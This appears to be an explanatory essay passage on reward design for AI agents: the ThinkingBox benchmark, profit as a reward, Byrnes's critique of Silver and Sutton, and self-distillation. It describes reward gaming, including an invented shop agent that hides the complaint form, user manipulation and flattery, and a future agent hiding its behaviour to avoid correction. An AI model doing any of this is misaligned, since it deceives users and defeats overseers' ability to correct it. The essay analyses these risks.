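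Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the same records. The agent has a policy manual of up to 3,700 words and talks to a customer or employee played by a language model, who reveals some facts only when asked. At the end, a program compares the database with the one that a correct solution would leave. In 30 of the 507 test tasks, a judge also checks something in the agent's final message, such as whether it kept confidential information secret. The reward is the product of all the checks:

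reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each check is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. An agent that refunds the right order but also opens a duplicate support ticket fails one check, so its reward is 0. The sequence of the agent's actions does not affect the reward.

The researchers used this reward with GRPO to train the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 187 separate tasks. Before training, they tried the model on a larger set and dropped the tasks it probably solved less than 8% or more than 90% of the time. On such tasks, every attempt in a group often gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. When this still happened during training, they replaced the group.

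The best version of the model came at step 50. The schedule called for 18 groups of eight attempts at each step. Not counting replacements, that makes 7,200 attempts by step 50, or about 38 per task. A real hotel would not let an agent practice the same cancellation that many times. The table gives the percentage of test attempts that passed every check.

| Workplace | Before training | After training |
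|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Hotel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Bank IT support | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Consulting support | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| Average | 51.7% | 60.8% |

The trained model outscored OpenAI's much more general GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) but not Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). A single score at the end of each attempt was enough for training, probably because the untrained model could already do most of the work. Given 20 attempts at each task, the untrained model succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but every time on only 11%, so training had to make it do reliably what it could already do sometimes.

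In the 477 tasks without a judge, the checks still pass an agent that makes the right change and then misinforms the customer about it. The simulated users stay polite and never change their minds. They are not supposed to misremember anything either, but sometimes they do. Two language models flagged 6.3% of about 19,000 user messages as unsupported or contradictory, and people who reviewed a sample confirmed about half of the flags in it.

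### Whether building the office counts as designing the reward

Only part of ThinkingBox belongs to the reward. The expected final database does, because it defines success, and so in effect does the policy manual, because it determines whether a late refund is allowed. But even with a perfect reward, the agent would still need the tools, the resettable records and the simulated customer, because they supply the experience it learns from. A defender of the claim could call all of ThinkingBox a reward function, since without it there would be nothing to score, but that stretches the term too far.

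Building an environment is therefore separate work, as in Yao's division of reinforcement learning into algorithm, environment and prior knowledge. ThinkingBox suggests that it can be the larger part, since the reward rule fits on one line while the consulting firm alone needed 18 connected systems and 30 database tables. But the experiment did not compare different rewards or algorithms, so it does not show how the three kinds of work rank by their effect on the results.

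Li and colleagues also kept the reward simple by removing tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program could not verify. Every remaining task has exactly one correct final state. Suppose a customer of ten years asks for a refund one day after the deadline. One manager would refuse and another would make an exception, and each could defend the decision. The benchmark excludes such cases, although in a real office they are often the ones that need judgement.

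### Profit as a reward

Profit is an obvious numerical measure of a business's success, but an agent would learn from it very slowly. Suppose a shop's monthly profit varies by about $10,000 for reasons unrelated to its prices, and a new price would add $1,000 a month. The shop would need about 800 months at each price before the difference in average profit was twice its standard error. A large online shop can get round this by showing different prices to thousands of customers at once, but a company can't test its choice of market this way because it can't repeat the choice thousands of times under the same conditions.

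Patel adds that results in such work may take months or years. The world also changes in the meantime, so a lesson from the first year may be wrong by the third. He therefore thinks an agent would have to learn from scarce experience. A better reward might still help if it gave reliable early signs of success, as researchers hope citations or expert ratings will do for scientific ideas. But finding out which early signs predict success would take the same scarce experience.

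Profit is an incomplete reward as well as a slow one. A shop can raise this year's profit by skipping repairs or misleading customers who will not return. Its owner may also care about things the accounts don't record, such as keeping staff employed through a bad winter.

### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

In their 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a way to supplement measures like profit. They observe that the world is full of measurable signals, including sales, error rates, exam results and energy use, and suggest that a neural network could choose and combine these signals to suit each user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the proposal at length in *“The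 Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination accordingly. The agent would therefore learn from plentiful signals in the world, while a small amount of human feedback would correct its goal.

In the invented example below, a shop's agent can choose among three plans. At first, its only reward is profit. The owner dislikes the complaints that follow, so the system starts subtracting complaints from the reward.

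| Plan | Profit | Recorded complaints | Reward: profit | Reward: profit minus complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure customers | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Sell honestly | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Pressure customers and hide the complaint form | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent has found only the first two plans, the adjustment makes honest selling score higher. Once it finds the third, no penalty on recorded complaints is large enough to do this. The owner would have to notice the missing form and add another signal.

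This is close to Byrnes's main objection. If every available combination of signals rewards some bad behaviour, a clever method of choosing among them does not help. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". A fitness agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and an agent rewarded for its user's satisfaction could manipulate the user. The GPT-4o update had already shown a mild version of such manipulation, when users' approval helped reward flattery.

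Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix such faults today by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the reward. He expects this to keep working for some time, but thinks it would fail with an agent that plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide its behaviour until nobody could stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger, but would also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

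He raises another difficulty that a better reward would not solve. Many agents plan with a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a person may refuse an addictive drug, even though it would activate their brain's reward system, because they have learned to dislike the idea of addiction. An agent could likewise pursue something its designers never rewarded. How an agent generalises from its rewards depends on the algorithm and training environment as well as the reward.

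Byrnes's most alarming predictions concern future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He separates these from current language models, which get much of their behaviour from human text, and admits that he may have misread a brief proposal. Even so, his objection shows that having plenty of measurements does not settle what to reward. A modest form of this problem already arises in systems in use. Microsoft describes training agents on signals from checking programs, human evaluators and users' behaviour. These signals differ in scale, delay and noise, and someone has to decide how much each should count.

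### Hoping that checkable practice carries over

Developers would not need a reward function for running a company if the skills a model learned on other tasks transferred to it. According to Patel, the leading AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach a model to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from new information in any setting.

There is good evidence that trained skills transfer to similar tasks. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, in one simulated business. The model's success rate on new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests, which included customer service for a shop and other uses of software tools. These tests are also checkable, and the skills they cover are close to the ones the model had practised. The rewards relied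 on rubrics written by experts, so even this transfer started from careful reward design.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has looked for progress on tasks less like the usual training tasks. Its original chart showed that the length of task leading models could complete, measured by how long people take, was doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

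Newsroom America reports that in one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) found it substantially better than an earlier model on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the new model could fully automate AI research and development.

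These results are compatible with some transfer but cannot measure it, because a model may have become better at philosophy through pre-training or through rewards from judges and human raters. Outsiders do not know how much each contributed. A direct test would train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, leave another copy without that training, and compare the two on work that experts score. The existing results still count against the idea that progress on checkable tasks automatically brings equal ability elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

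Internal figures from AI companies support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Besides being harder to check than benchmarks, everyday work involves unclear instructions and half-documented systems. The gap is therefore evidence of limited transfer to messy work in general, and only indirect evidence about rewards.

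Patel's evidence that transfer is weak is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models can get worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into it. Handling longer texts is different from handling new kinds of task, and he is right that the wider question of transfer is open.

### Learning without a final score

Another approach keeps the model learning after its release. A model that has spent a week in a company may have learned who approves invoices and which customers pay late, but it holds this only in its context, the text it can currently process, and loses it when the session ends. Long contexts also take a lot of memory. By Patel's figures, one version of the open model Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes for each token, so a million tokens of experience would take about 320 gigabytes.

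On-policy self-distillation moves it into the model's parameters. The teacher is the model with the whole week in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student attempts a task, and training nudges each of its predictions towards what the teacher would have predicted at that point. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own attempts rather than someone else's.

Suppose the company sends its invoices to Maria, while most companies send them to an accounts department. One simple measure of the mismatch is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

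| Next word | Student | Teacher | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| accounts | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 |

Training on this measure makes "Maria" more likely and "accounts" less likely. Once the two sets of probabilities match, both logarithms are zero and the student stops changing. This method gives the student a signal for every word, instead of an outcome reward's single number for the whole attempt, and nobody has to score the result. Training on the transcript itself would teach the model to recite the week's messages, when it only needed a few lessons from them. This method avoids that problem.

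The teacher's advice loses its value after the student makes a serious mistake, because the teacher would never have been in that position. Patel mentions a variant in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher infers, because the method relies on the model's own interpretation of events instead of an outcome reward. If the agent pressed customers hard and sales rose that week, it may have inferred that pressure works, and self-distillation would pass on that conclusion as faithfully as it passes on Maria's name.

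Patel also considers a more speculative method: having the model build a simulation of its workplace and practise there overnight. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one and could probably have beaten a human beginner after two hours of real play. A simulated company would let the model repeat business decisions, but the model would have to predict how customers and rivals would respond and define what counts as doing well. It could then become very good at exploiting errors in its own simulation.

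Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting quickly. He says current AI is worse at both. It learns less from each experience, which is a problem with the learning algorithm. It is also worse than people at judging its own results in a way that stays reliable when it is trying to score well, which is a reward problem. He sees both as matters of degree and expects both to improve.

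Patel's forecast for the end of 2027 still includes a reward. He imagines an AI that works beside someone for a week and then receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If it gets a thumbs-up, the model absorbs what it learned that week. This is a sparse outcome reward, since one verdict covers hundreds of decisions, and the user must give it before most of the consequences are known. An owner who sees only the week's higher sales may approve of an agent that pressed customers hard, and its next version will then start with that habit.
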